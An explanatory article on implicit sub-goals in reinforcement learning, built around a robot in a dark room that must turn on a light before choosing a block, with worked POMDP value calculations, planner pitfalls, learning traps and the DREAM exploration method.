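# Implicit sub-goals in reinforcement learning: why an agent must learn to switch on its own perception first

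## A robot in a dark room, and the terms needed to describe it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an *agent*, the program or robot that chooses the actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An *implicit sub-goal* is a condition that the agent must bring about to earn its reward, although the condition is not part of the reward function. Many implicit sub-goals concern perception. A robot rewarded for picking the right object must be able to tell the objects apart, and if its sensors do not allow that, it must first move closer or turn on a light.

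A robot is in a dark room with a blue block and a red block in front of it, one on the left and one on the right. In the dark, both look the same grey. Before each attempt, or *episode*, a fair coin decides which side the blue block goes on, so memories of earlier episodes do not help. The robot can reach both blocks and a light switch without seeing them. Pressing the blue block ends the episode with a reward of +10, and pressing the red one ends it with −10. Flicking the switch gives a reward of −1, and waiting gives 0. Each step of delay multiplies a later reward by 0.9.

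The +10 and −10 are the *task reward*, the number the designer gives for the result wanted and for nothing else. The 1 is the price of a movement, and the robot pays it whether the flick turns the light on or off. No part of the reward depends on whether the room is lit. Yet a good agent turns the light on first, because a press in the dark is a coin toss and a press in the light is not. (The room is a stripped-down relative of the simulated playroom that Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, described in 2004, where the blocks also look grey until the light goes on.)

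### Reward, policy and value

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the appeal of programming agents by reward and punishment "without needing to specify how the task is ...". The designer specifies the result and leaves the agent to work out the steps towards it, including any implicit sub-goals. After each action the agent receives an immediate reward, but it isn't told which action would have been best in the long run.

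A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent may meet. "Press the left block" is a policy for the dark room, and so is "flick the switch, then press whichever block looks blue". The *value* of a situation under a policy is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

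Here $r_0$ is the reward for the next action, $r_1$ is the reward for the one after, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, which is 0.9 in this room. The blue block's 10 points count as 10 if the robot presses it on its first step, 9 on its second and 8.1 on its third. Waiting therefore makes any points the robot earns later count for less. An *optimal* policy is one with the highest value.

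The survey interprets the discount factor in several ways, including as an interest rate and as the probability of living another step. Its size can change which policy is best. In one of the survey's small examples, an agent choosing among three routes should take the second at $\gamma = 0.9$ but the first at $\gamma = 0.2$, because the first route's reward comes sooner. The discount factor can also affect whether any plan that starts with an unrewarded step, as the robot's does, is the best one.

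### The room as a POMDP

The simplest formal model of such problems, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the agent always knows what state the world is in. The robot in the dark room doesn't, so it needs a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent acts on a world whose state it only partly observes. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by six components, which in the dark room are as follows.

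| Piece | What it is | In the dark room |
|---|---|---|
| States $S$ | The ways the world can be | Blue on the left or right, light off or on: four states, and a fifth for "episode over" |
| Actions $A$ | What the agent can do | Press left, press right, flick the switch, wait |
| Transitions $T(s,a,s')$ | The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | A flick reverses the light and leaves the blocks alone; waiting changes nothing; a press ends the episode |
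| Reward $R(s,a)$ | The expected immediate reward | +10 for pressing the side where blue is, −10 for the other side, −1 for a flick, 0 for waiting |
| Observations $\Omega$ | What the sensors can report | "Both grey", "blue on the left", "blue on the right" |
| Observation model $O(s',a,o)$ | The probability of report $o$ once action $a$ has led to state $s'$ | Light off: "both grey" for certain. Light on: the true colours for certain |

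The light appears in the transitions and the observation model but not in the reward, which depends on the position of the blue block and on the action.

Since the robot cannot observe the state directly, it has to act on a *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given all it has seen and done. At the start the belief is ½ for "blue on the left, light off" and ½ for "blue on the right, light off". Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra reject, as a general method, acting as if the most likely state were true, because an agent has to take its degree of uncertainty into account. In the dark room, a robot using that method would pick one of the two equally likely states, press a block at once and be wrong half the time. A correctly computed belief is all the memory the agent needs, because any further detail of its history adds no information about the present state.

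After each action $a$ and report $o$, the agent replaces its old belief $b$ by a new one, $b'$, according to the rules of probability:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how well it fits the report, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the robot flicks the switch and sees blue on the left. Carrying the belief forward gives ½ for "blue on the left, light on" and ½ for "blue on the right, light on". The report has probability 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so multiplying each belief by the matching probability gives ½ and 0. Before the flick, the chance of this report was ½, and dividing by it gives a new belief of 1 for blue on the left and 0 for blue on the right.

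If the robot had waited instead, it would have seen two grey blocks. In the dark, it sees this with probability 1 wherever the blue block is. Both products are therefore ½, the denominator is 1, and the belief does not change, however many times the robot looks in the dark.

Most sensors fall between these extremes. In the *tiger problem*, the textbook example in the 1998 paper, an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, and opening the tiger's door earns −100. The agent can also listen, which earns −1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds, one growl on the left raises its belief that the tiger is there to 0.85, and a second growl on the same side raises it to about 0.97.

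The POMDP framework has no separate category for actions such as listening or flicking a switch. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. For example, a robot that drives down a corridor into a wall has changed its position and also learned that the corridor is a dead end.

### What makes the light an implicit sub-goal

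The word "must" in the definition applies to optimal policies. In the dark, the robot can still earn +10 by luck in half of all episodes, but it cannot earn the reward reliably. A lit room counts as an implicit sub-goal because every optimal policy lights the room before pressing a block, although the reward function has no term for doing so.

The dark room closely resembles a standard test problem called the one-dimensional Light Dark problem. In the version used in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022), an agent moves along a line and receives reports of its position that grow noisier the farther it is from a light at position 10. Its goal lies in the dark. The planning programs that collect the most reward send the agent to the light first, to find out where it is, and then to the goal. The light therefore "becomes a necessary subgoal", as the paper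 puts it. To illustrate this, the paper also includes a handwritten policy that steers to the light and then moves 10 units down to the goal. A person wrote the detour into that policy, whereas the planners found it by calculation.

That is the difference between an implicit sub-goal and an explicit one, which the designer writes down. Designers often write sub-goals down, and one common tool for this is the *option*, a reusable subroutine, such as "turn the light on", with its own reward and conditions for starting and stopping. Singh and colleagues note that in most work with options, the designer has to supply the set. A dark-room robot would have an explicit sub-goal if it had a ready-made light-on option or earned a point for a lit room.

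*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) uses the term "implicit sub-goals" differently, to mean conditions that a human has in mind but has not stated, which the machine must infer. In the dark-room example, the best policy would begin at the switch even if nobody, including the designer, had thought about the light.

The light is also an *instrumental* goal, which an agent pursues only because it leads to something else. An agent pursues a *terminal* goal for its own sake. Suppose the robot can hear the blue block hum. If it values light only instrumentally, it will leave the switch alone, since flicking it would reduce its reward by 1 and give it no useful information. A robot that values light for its own sake will flick the switch anyway. In the original, silent room, both robots would turn on the light and press the blue block, so an onlooker could not distinguish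 them by watching a single episode.

With more data, it may be possible to tell why an agent goes to the light. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) tests this on a two-dimensional version of the light-dark problem. Inverse optimal control infers the costs that would explain an agent's behaviour. The model has an adjustable term that, when positive, describes an agent that seeks light more than the task requires. Either a positive term or uncertainty about position could explain why an agent visits the light before the target. Given 100 trajectories, the method correctly attributed the detour to uncertainty. However, the agents were simulated, and the method started from a model of the task with only a few unknowns.

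Finally, calling the light a sub-goal implies nothing about the agent's internal workings. An agent can play the dark room perfectly with three rules: if both blocks look grey, flick the switch; if the left one looks blue, press left; if the right one looks blue, press right. Nothing in these rules represents a goal, or even a belief.

The tiger problem illustrates the same point with a less trivial policy. Kaelbling and colleagues first solve it over the whole continuous range of beliefs, then redraw the solution as a small diagram they call a *plan graph*. An agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is keeps listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If its hearing is right only 65% of the time, it needs a lead of five and a larger graph. A machine that follows the graph stores its current place in the diagram but no probabilities, yet it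 gathers information as well as any machine could. Watching a particular trained network flick the switch therefore doesn't show whether that network contains something richer, such as an internal representation of "get the light on".

### Seeing the world and seeing the reward

The dark-room robot cannot see the world, but it still receives the +10 or −10 when it presses a block in the dark. The reward arrives after the press has ended the episode, so it cannot guide that press, but a learning robot can use it in later episodes. In the standard model that Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe, the agent likewise receives a reward signal at every step.

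The robot can also have the opposite problem. Suppose the light is on, so the robot can see the colours, but its score goes to a log file it cannot open. It can see what it has done but not how well it has done. The light switch cannot fix this. The robot would need a way to observe its score, which is a separate problem with its own theory. The two problems can also occur together, for example if the room is dark and the score appears on an unlit display on the wall. "The robot cannot see whether it is succeeding" could describe any of these cases, and each needs a different remedy.

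### Two older lines of work

The mathematics came from control theory and operations research. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied how to control a random process without full knowledge of its state. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, considered a controller that receives only outputs probabilistically related to the hidden state, and used machine maintenance as an example. The 1998 paper by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra aimed to bring these techniques into artificial intelligence.

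Robotics researchers arrived at a similar idea through work with cameras. *Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) traces it to a 1970 thesis by J. Martin Tenenbaum, in which a computer adjusted its own camera as part of recognising objects. A year later, Barrow and Popplestone suggested that a machine might walk round an object or prod it to resolve an ambiguity, but they proposed no method, and other researchers did not take up the suggestion. The idea returned in the 1980s, when Bajcsy defined active perception as a problem of controlling how data are gathered, based on how the system has interpreted the data so far.

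Bajcsy and colleagues now require an active perceiver to know *why* it wishes to sense, and they expressly exclude a fixed, prespecified control loop. By their standard the three-rule robot is not an active perceiver, although it turns on the light every time. A looser definition of active perception, acting in order to sense better, fits the dark room more closely. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, distinguish active perception, which only moves a sensor, from *interactive* perception, which also alters the world, and then use "active perception" for both. Using a light switch is interactive perception because it changes the room.

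Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, combined active perception with reinforcement learning. Their agent must simultaneously learn both the *overt* actions that change the world and the *perceptual* actions that only redirect its attention. They saw that this problem is circular, because the agent needs an accurate picture of the relevant parts of the world to learn the task, but must already know how to do the task to learn which parts are relevant.

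## How the reward and the sensors together give the light switch its value

An agent that has to learn faces the circular problem that Whitehead and Ballard describe. An agent that already has a correct model of the room avoids this problem because it can calculate the light's value before it has ever touched the switch.

### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The calculation uses the *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that may follow it. For an agent that acts on a belief $b$, the equation is

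$$V(b) = \max_a\left[\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V(b_{a,o})\right]$$

For each action $a$, the first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects, given its belief. The second sum runs over the reports the sensors might return. Each report $o$ would leave the agent with a new belief, $b_{a,o}$, given by the update rule in the previous section. The equation weights the value of that belief by the probability of the report and discounts it by one step. The maximum then selects the best action. The task reward enters the equation through $R$, and the sensors enter through the probabilities of the reports and the resulting beliefs.

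An agent that maximises this quantity cannot gain by deceiving itself, although, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, it appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Its beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so they match the true probabilities, and the expected reward is the reward the agent will get on average.

In the dark room at even odds, the robot has to compare three kinds of action:

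- Pressing either block is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, and the episode ends.
- Flicking the switch earns −1 now. On the next step the robot sees the colours, and a press is worth 10. The total is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.
- Waiting earns nothing and leaves the belief as it was, so it is worth 0.9 times the value of the present situation. Since that value is 8, waiting is worth 7.2.

The robot should therefore flick the switch. The flick itself earns a reward of only −1. The rest of the 8 comes from the next action, because the light raises the value of a press from 0 to 10.

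That improvement of 10 is the *value of information*, the extra reward an agent can expect if it observes something before it acts. Here the movement subtracts 1 from it, and the delay subtracts another 1 because the 10 points count as 9 a step later. Kaelbling and colleagues describe good behaviour in a POMDP as resting on something like a value-of-information calculation, "only more complex", because one action may bring reward, provide information and change the world at once.

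### What the reward contributes

Suppose that the robot has had a hint and gives probability $p$, at least ½, to blue being on the left. Pressing left at once is then worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$. Flicking the switch is still worth 8, because the light removes all doubt however much there was. Looking pays when

$$8 > 20p - 10, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 0.9$$

By symmetry, a robot that leans towards the right should look as long as $p$ is above 0.1. When $p$ is exactly 0.9, the light raises the value of the press from 8 to 10, but the movement and the delay cancel that gain of 2.

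Plotted against $p$, the robot's best value starts at 10, falls to 8 at $p = 0.1$, stays level until $p = 0.9$ and climbs back to 10. Each of the three straight pieces gives the value of one plan: press right, flick and then press whichever block is blue, or press left. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the value function of any POMDP with a limited number of steps is likewise made of linear pieces and never bulges upward in the middle, where the agent is unsure of the state and cannot choose its actions well.

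The rewards from the blocks matter as much as the belief. In the table, only these rewards change, while the sensors, the switch and the even odds stay the same.

| Blue pays | Red pays | Press at once | Flick, then press the better block |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 0 | 8 |
| +10 | +10 | 10 | 8 |
| +10 | +6 | 8 | 8 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| +10 | −100 | −45 | 8 |

If both blocks give the same reward, switching on the light is no longer a sub-goal. The robot still can't tell the colours in the dark, but knowing them would not change its reward. If red gives 6 points, looking and guessing are equally good, and if red gives more, guessing is better. If only 1 point is at stake, switching on the light loses more reward than a correct press can add after the delay.

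The −100 in the last row raises the confidence that the robot needs before it acts blind. Pressing left is now worth $110p - 100$, which exceeds 8 only when $p$ is above about 0.98. The penalty doesn't make the light more valuable in itself, since a robot that can see never presses red.

### What the sensors contribute

Now restore the original rewards and put a poor bulb in the lamp. It shows the true arrangement of the colours with probability $q$ and the two colours swapped otherwise, and looking again only repeats the same picture. At even odds, the robot believes what it sees with probability $q$, so the press that follows is worth $20q - 10$, or $10(2q - 1)$. The flick is worth

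$$-1 + 9(2q - 1)$$

This is 8 for a perfect bulb, 4.4 for one that is right 80% of the time and −1 for one that shows random colours. The switch pays only when $q$ exceeds 5/9, or about 0.556. (If the bulb made a fresh error at every step, the robot could stand in the light and count reports, paying only in delay. The threshold would then drop to about 0.54.)

Flicking the switch and then pressing the side that looks blue is worth $18q - 10$, and pressing the likelier side without looking is worth $20p - 10$, so looking is better exactly when $p < 0.9q$. Setting $q = 1$ gives the earlier threshold of 0.9 for the belief, and setting $p = ½$ gives the earlier threshold of 0.556 for the bulb.

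When the robot's confidence in its best guess is between $0.9q$ and $q$, the report could still change its choice, but the expected gain is too small to justify switching on the light. Above $q$, the report could not change the choice. For example, a robot that is 85% sure of the left block and has a bulb that is right 80% of the time would still press left after seeing blue on the right, so the light would be worthless to it even if switching it on carried no penalty.

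The robot also needs to know how often its bulb shows the true colours. A bulb that always swaps the colours is as useful as a perfect one if the robot knows about the swap, because the robot can press whichever block looks red. But if the robot trusts a bulb that is right only 30% of the time, it will flick the switch, press the wrong block in 70% of episodes and average −4.6, whereas guessing in the dark would average 0.

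### How long to listen for the tiger

In the tiger problem, listening gives a reward of −1, and opening a door gives either +10 or −100. The agent can listen repeatedly, getting an unreliable report each time, so it has to decide when to stop.

Opening a door at once, at even odds, is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one growl on the left, opening the right door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl on the left raises that value to about +6.7.

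Growls can also disagree, which puts the agent back at even odds. An agent that listens until one side leads by two needs about 2.7 growls on average, so its expected result is about 6.7 − 2.7, or +4 per game before discounting. That is 49 points better than opening a door at random, even though listening itself never earns anything.

In a single game without discounting, waiting for a lead of three would be even better, with an average total reward of about +5.2. But the agent that Kaelbling and colleagues study discounts later rewards and plays repeatedly, because the tiger moves to a random door each time one opens. Each extra growl delays all later games, and a lead of two is best. The amount of information worth gathering therefore depends on what else the agent could do with its time.

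On the last step of a short tiger game, an agent whose belief lies between 0.1 and 0.9 should listen, even though it will have no chance to use what it hears. Listening gives a reward of −1, opening a door has a lower expected reward, and the agent has no penalty-free action such as waiting. An onlooker would think the agent was gathering information, when it was only choosing the action with the highest expected reward. With two or three steps left, the agent should never open a door, however sure it is, because opening one resets the tiger and leaves the agent with nothing useful to do afterwards.

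### Travelling to the light

A robot in the light-dark problem has to travel to gather information, whereas the listener in the tiger problem can gather it where it stands. *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (Platt, Tedrake and colleagues, 2010) presents a version in which the robot moves on a plane and its goal is the origin. The robot senses its position with an error whose variance is $\tfrac12(5-x)^2$, where $x$ is its horizontal coordinate. The variance is 12.5 at the goal and 0 along the brightest line, at $x = 5$.

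The robot started at (2.5, 0), but its estimate was (2, 2), with a wide margin of error. Its planner searched for a path through beliefs instead of positions, so a step that only sharpened the estimate could count as progress. To keep the search manageable, the planner assumed that the most likely observation would always arrive, and it replanned whenever events departed too far from the plan.

The resulting path ran to the right, away from the goal, lingered at $x = 5$ and then turned back. In the simulated run, the robot at first moved as if it were at (2, 2). It corrected the mistake as it came into the light, then followed a nearly straight line to the origin.

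Platt and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot arm that had to find a puck with a laser rangefinder. Before approaching the puck, the arm moved the laser up and down in front of it, a scanning motion that nobody had programmed. Each distance reading can reduce the uncertainty in only one direction, so the plan alternated between directions.

However, these detours are not quite implicit sub-goals in the dark-room sense. The cost function has no term for light, but it heavily penalizes any uncertainty about the robot's position that remains at the end.

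Later versions removed that reward. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, give 100 for the right result, −100 for the wrong one and −1 for each step. Certainty is valuable there only because a mistake scores 200 points less than a success. The problem is still in use. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) has a two-dimensional version with +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting an obstacle and −2 for each step. Beacons halve the variance of the position reports, and approaching one earns no reward. Since there are beacons at both the start and the goal, a detour to one may not increase the total reward.

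Even with a perfect model, a planner can miss the value of looking if it takes a shortcut in the calculation. One popular shortcut, *QMDP*, scores each action as if the agent will know the true state from the next step onwards. In the dark room, a QMDP robot scores flicking the switch at −1 + 9 = 8 and waiting at 0 + 9 = 9, because it assumes it will know the state after either action. It therefore waits, learns nothing, and computes the same scores at every later step, so it never turns on the light.

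Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a widely used kind of planner can make this error without anyone intending it. The planner imagines many possible futures and groups them by what the agent would observe. When observations are continuous measurements, no two imagined futures produce exactly the same one, so each group contains a single possible state. The simulated agent therefore always seems to know where it is after one observation, and gathering information looks pointless. Keeping several possible states in each group and weighting them by how well they fit the observation fixes the problem.

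Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that a planner with this flaw had still done remarkably well at simulated motorway driving. The flaw matters when an agent must give up reward to get information, which is why QMDP fell short on the one-dimensional light-dark problem in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*. In the same tests, more planning time did not always increase the planners' reward.

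### Blackwell's theorem

The thresholds above all apply when the agent must give up some reward to get information. For information that requires no such sacrifice, the statistician David Blackwell proved a general result in 1951 and extended it in 1953. It compares two sources of information, such as two sensors. Sensor B is a *garbling* of sensor A if someone who saw only A's readings could imitate B's by adding noise to them. According to Blackwell's theorem, B is a garbling of A exactly when every decision maker, whatever its rewards, can expect to do at least as well with A as with B.

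The robot's view in the dark is a garbling of its view in the light, because replacing every picture with two grey blocks would produce it. The view under a bulb that is right 80% of the time is likewise a garbling of the view under a perfect one. If the light came on by itself, with no penalty or delay, it could therefore never reduce the robot's expected reward, whatever rewards the blocks gave. The robot could always ignore what it saw and press the block it would have pressed in the dark.

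The theorem doesn't rank every pair of sensors. If the blocks also differed in weight, a lamp would reveal their colours and a scale would reveal their weights, and neither sensor's reports would be a garbling of the other's. The lamp would be more useful to a robot rewarded for the blue block, and the scale to one rewarded for the heavier block. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that better information increases the reward in every case. If both blocks give a reward of 10, the robot gets 10 with or without the light.

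Its guarantee covers an ideal decision maker acting alone. The robot that trusted a bad bulb lost points because its model was wrong. Other agents can also make the guarantee fail by reacting to what the robot knows. For example, a shopkeeper who sees that the robot can tell the blocks apart may charge more for the blue one. The guarantee also requires the reward to depend on the world and the action, not on what the agent sees.

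### When the robot need not turn on the light

Whether the robot must turn on the light therefore depends partly on the penalty for flicking the switch. If that penalty is $c$ instead of 1, looking is worth $9 - c$, and it is worthwhile only when $p$ is below $0.95 - c/20$. With a penalty of 5, a robot that is 70% sure has no reason to look, and with a penalty of 9, even a robot at even odds gains nothing by looking.

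Distance has a similar effect. Suppose the robot is 70% sure, so a press is worth 4 points, and the switch is across the room. Even if walking carries no penalty, each step multiplies the 8 points by 0.9. The trip is worth making if the switch is six steps away (4.3 points) but not if it is seven steps away (3.8).

A short horizon removes the sub-goal. If the robot has time for only one action, a flick is worth −1 and a blind press is worth 0. A very low discount factor has the same effect, since a flick at even odds is worth $-1 + 10\gamma$, which is better than a blind press only when $\gamma$ is above 0.1. In both cases, leaving the light off is optimal, though it would look careless to an observer.

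The robot can also do without the light if it has good reason to be confident about where the blue block is. If it saw the blocks before the bulb went out, and nobody has moved them since, it should press blue from memory and earn 10 points rather than lose 2 of them by turning the light back on. If its memory is only 90% reliable, the two options have the same expected score. And if the blocks kept their places from one episode to the next, the robot would need only one blind press to learn the arrangement, because it could infer from the reward which side was blue.

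In *Lights out*, Ordonez, Tromp and colleagues (2023) trained agents to act blind in this way. One of their motivating examples is a light bulb that breaks, which changes the agent's view but not the right route through the room. Their agent had to cross a maze in which it received no observation at certain positions. An ordinary agent is trained to choose each action from the latest observation, so it has no basis for choosing one at those positions.

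Their network turns the last clear observation into an internal summary. At each blind step, it updates the summary using only the action just taken, then uses it to estimate future reward. The training penalises differences between the estimates made after several blind steps and those the network would make if it could see. During training, the agent also goes blind at random for a fixed number of steps, so that it learns from its own behaviour both with and without sight. Ordonez and colleagues report that the agent coped with longer blind stretches than it had trained on.

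Their maze has no light switch, so the agent never has to choose between looking and relying on memory. The experiment shows that darkness alone doesn't necessarily create a sub-goal, because an agent can use its memory to get through a dark corridor it has seen before. However, no amount of training would teach it the result of a coin toss it never saw.

### From the dark room to "Reward is enough"

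Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a much broader claim in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and its abilities, including perception, "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward" (quoted in Bowling and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022). On this view, a designer needs no separate objective for seeing, because an agent that maximises reward in a sufficiently demanding world will need to see.

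The claim differs from Sutton's older idea, the reward hypothesis, that a single stream of reward can express anything we mean by a goal. Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to be true, without confirming or refuting it outright. A designer could accept that "press the blue block" can be expressed perfectly in points and still doubt that points would produce an agent that looks.

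Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the broader claim, including its application to perception, and mocks it as "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction of everything to profit. The dark room supports a narrower position than either side's. Reward can explain why an agent uses a sense it has, but not how the agent came to have that sense. The designer need not add a reward term for light, because the robot learns to look from the existing reward together with a camera, a working bulb and a switch within reach. If the bulb were replaced with one that shows random colours, the same rewards of +10 and −10 would produce a robot that never touches the switch.

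*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) raises a different objection. Silver and colleagues assume that the reward is a single number and that weighted combinations can stand in for several objectives; the reply disputes that this is the best general approach. The dark room's reward is such a combination, with the penalty for a movement and the reward for a correct press set at 1 to 10. Every threshold in this section depends on that ratio. A designer who set the penalty for flicking the switch at 9 because electricity seemed important would have removed the agent's reason to look, perhaps without noticing.

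An agent also may not learn the behaviour that maximises reward. The value of 8 points for the flick is calculated from the true transitions and the true observation model, and it assumes that the robot will press the blue block once it can see it. An untrained robot knows neither the transitions nor the observation model, and it has not yet learned to press the blue block. While it still presses at random in a lit room, the light is worth exactly −1 to it, and trial and error may teach it to leave the switch alone.

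## Why trial-and-error learning can miss the switch

Light is useful only to a robot that presses by colour, and the robot can learn to press by colour only in the light. Let $u$ be the probability that the robot presses the blue block once the room is lit. A press in the light is then worth $10(2u-1)$, and flicking the switch first is worth

$$-1 + 9(2u - 1) = 18u - 10$$

Using the switch scores 8 on average for a trained robot ($u = 1$) and −1 for a beginner that presses at random ($u = 0.5$), compared with 0 for guessing in the dark. A learning algorithm makes the robot repeat whatever has scored better, so the beginner learns to avoid the switch. Using the switch scores better than guessing only when $u$ exceeds 5/9, or about 0.556, and the robot needs practice in a lit room to reach that level.

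The threshold is the same as for a bad bulb, because a robot that lacks the skill to use good information gets as little benefit from it as it would from bad information. However, the robot can improve $u$ with practice, but it can't improve the bulb.

### How deep the trap is

Suppose the robot flicks the switch in a fraction $f$ of its episodes and guesses in the rest. Its average reward is $f(18u - 10)$. Many learning algorithms work by *gradient ascent*, which changes each adjustable number in proportion to its effect on the reward. Here the two effects are

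$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f} = 18u - 10, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial u} = 18f$$

For a beginner, the first is −1, so $f$ falls. The second is positive, so $u$ rises, but it rises more slowly the less often the robot turns on the light.

The outcome depends on how often the robot flicks the switch at the start. In an idealised version with no noise and the same learning rate for both numbers, a robot that starts by flicking it in more than 1/18 of its episodes (about 5.6%) gets $u$ past 5/9 in time, and both numbers then rise together. If it starts below 1/18, it gives up the switch before $u$ reaches 5/9 and keeps guessing, for an average of 0.

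In the original room, a robot that picks among its four actions at random flicks the switch on its first step in a quarter of episodes, so most learners should escape the trap. Escaping is harder when mistakes carry large penalties. If the red block gives −100, a beginner loses 45 points per press on average, with or without light, and soon learns to wait forever for 0. Flicking the switch is better than waiting only when $u$ exceeds about 0.92, and a beginner that has stopped pressing blocks cannot become that skilled.

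### Finding the switch, crediting it and remembering what it showed

The trap is also harder to escape when the switch is farther away. Suppose the robot must take four particular steps across the room and then flick the switch, choosing from four actions each time. Acting at random, it would produce that sequence about once in 1,024 tries ($4^5$). If walking carries no penalty, the trip would be worth 5.2 points to a trained robot, but a beginner that makes it once in a thousand episodes is far below the 1/18 it would need. If the sequence required ten exact actions, the odds would be about one in a million.

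If the robot reaches the switch, sees blue on the left and presses left, it still has to work out which actions led to the reward. The 10 points arrive with the press, but the flick that made them likely earned −1. *Q-learning*, a standard method, keeps an estimate of each action's value and corrects it using the estimate for the situation that follows. In its simplest form, it moves credit back by one action per trip. The first successful trip raises only the estimate for the press, and the second also raises the estimate for the flick. The estimate for the first step across the room doesn't rise until the sixth.

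Other methods credit every action in an episode with the final result. This avoids the delay but adds noise. In the original room, a flick followed by a press returns either +8 or −10. If the robot's skill improves from $u = 0.5$ to $u = 0.6$, the average return rises from −1 to 0.8, but individual returns vary around the average by about 9 points. The robot would need roughly a hundred flicks to tell the two averages apart. The same problem can arise across episodes. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) notes that an agent with several episodes for exploring may have to work out which of them made later success possible.

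The need for memory is a further obstacle when the agent gets only a brief view. The lamp in the dark room stays on, so the three-rule robot manages without memory. If a flash lasting one step replaced the lamp, and the blocks were two steps away from the switch, both blocks would look grey again by the time the robot reached them, just as if it had never used the flash.

In their survey of reinforcement learning, Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent can do very badly when it treats places that look alike as the same place. In their example, a robot has to get from an office to a printer, and any fixed rule that picks an action from the current view alone takes an infinite number of steps on average. Q-learning is not guaranteed to settle on an answer in such cases, and in some simple environments it oscillates.

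*Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a test problem called HeavenHell, which combines all these obstacles. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell, and the two may swap places between episodes. Only a priest can tell the agent which side heaven is on, and he stands in the opposite direction. The agent must walk away from its goal to get the answer, then walk back and remember it until it reaches the fork, where it observes only its position.

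An agent with a recurrent network or a transformer can store the priest's answer, but it has to learn to do so. Storing the answer is useful only if the agent acts on it, which the agent can't learn to do until it has stored the answer. Training can also fail because recurrent networks usually learn by tracing errors back through a limited number of past steps. If the answer came before those steps, no correction reaches the point where the network should have stored it.

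### DREAM: learning to explore separately from learning the task

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, described this mutual dependence as a chicken-and-egg problem in *meta-reinforcement learning*, where an agent trains on many related problems so that it can master a new one within a few episodes. In their set-up, the agent first gathers information in an *exploration* episode and then uses it in *exploitation* episodes, and only the rewards from the exploitation episodes count. A robot chef in an unfamiliar kitchen has no reason to look for the ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it can find them.

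Liu and colleagues isolated this difficulty in a very small example, where one exploratory action reveals which problem the agent faces and the others reveal nothing. In *end-to-end* training, the agent learns to explore from the rewards it later gets in the task. At first it can't use the information from the revealing action, so it rates that action low and afterwards tries it only by accident. With eight actions and a random choice a tenth of the time, the agent tries it about once in 80 episodes. For a more general version of the example, Liu and colleagues prove that their own method, DREAM, needs fewer samples than end-to-end training by a factor of at least the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^H|\mathcal{M}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps and $|\mathcal{M}|$ the number of problems.

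DREAM gives exploring and doing the task separate objectives. During training every problem has an identifying number $\mu$, which an encoder network turns into a code $z$. The task policy receives the code, so it can learn the task without any exploration. The encoder and the task policy train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(z;\mu)\right] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu)$$

The first term is the task reward the agent can expect. The second penalises the amount of information the code carries about the problem, which strips out details the task doesn't need, such as the colour of the kitchen walls. A separate exploration policy then earns a reward at each step for making the code easier to guess:

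$$r_t = \log q(z \mid h_{t+1}) - \log q(z \mid h_t) - c$$

Here $h_t$ is what the agent has seen so far, $q$ is a decoder network that predicts the code from $h_t$, and $c$ is a small penalty for each step. After training, there is no useful identifying number, so the task policy uses the decoder's prediction.

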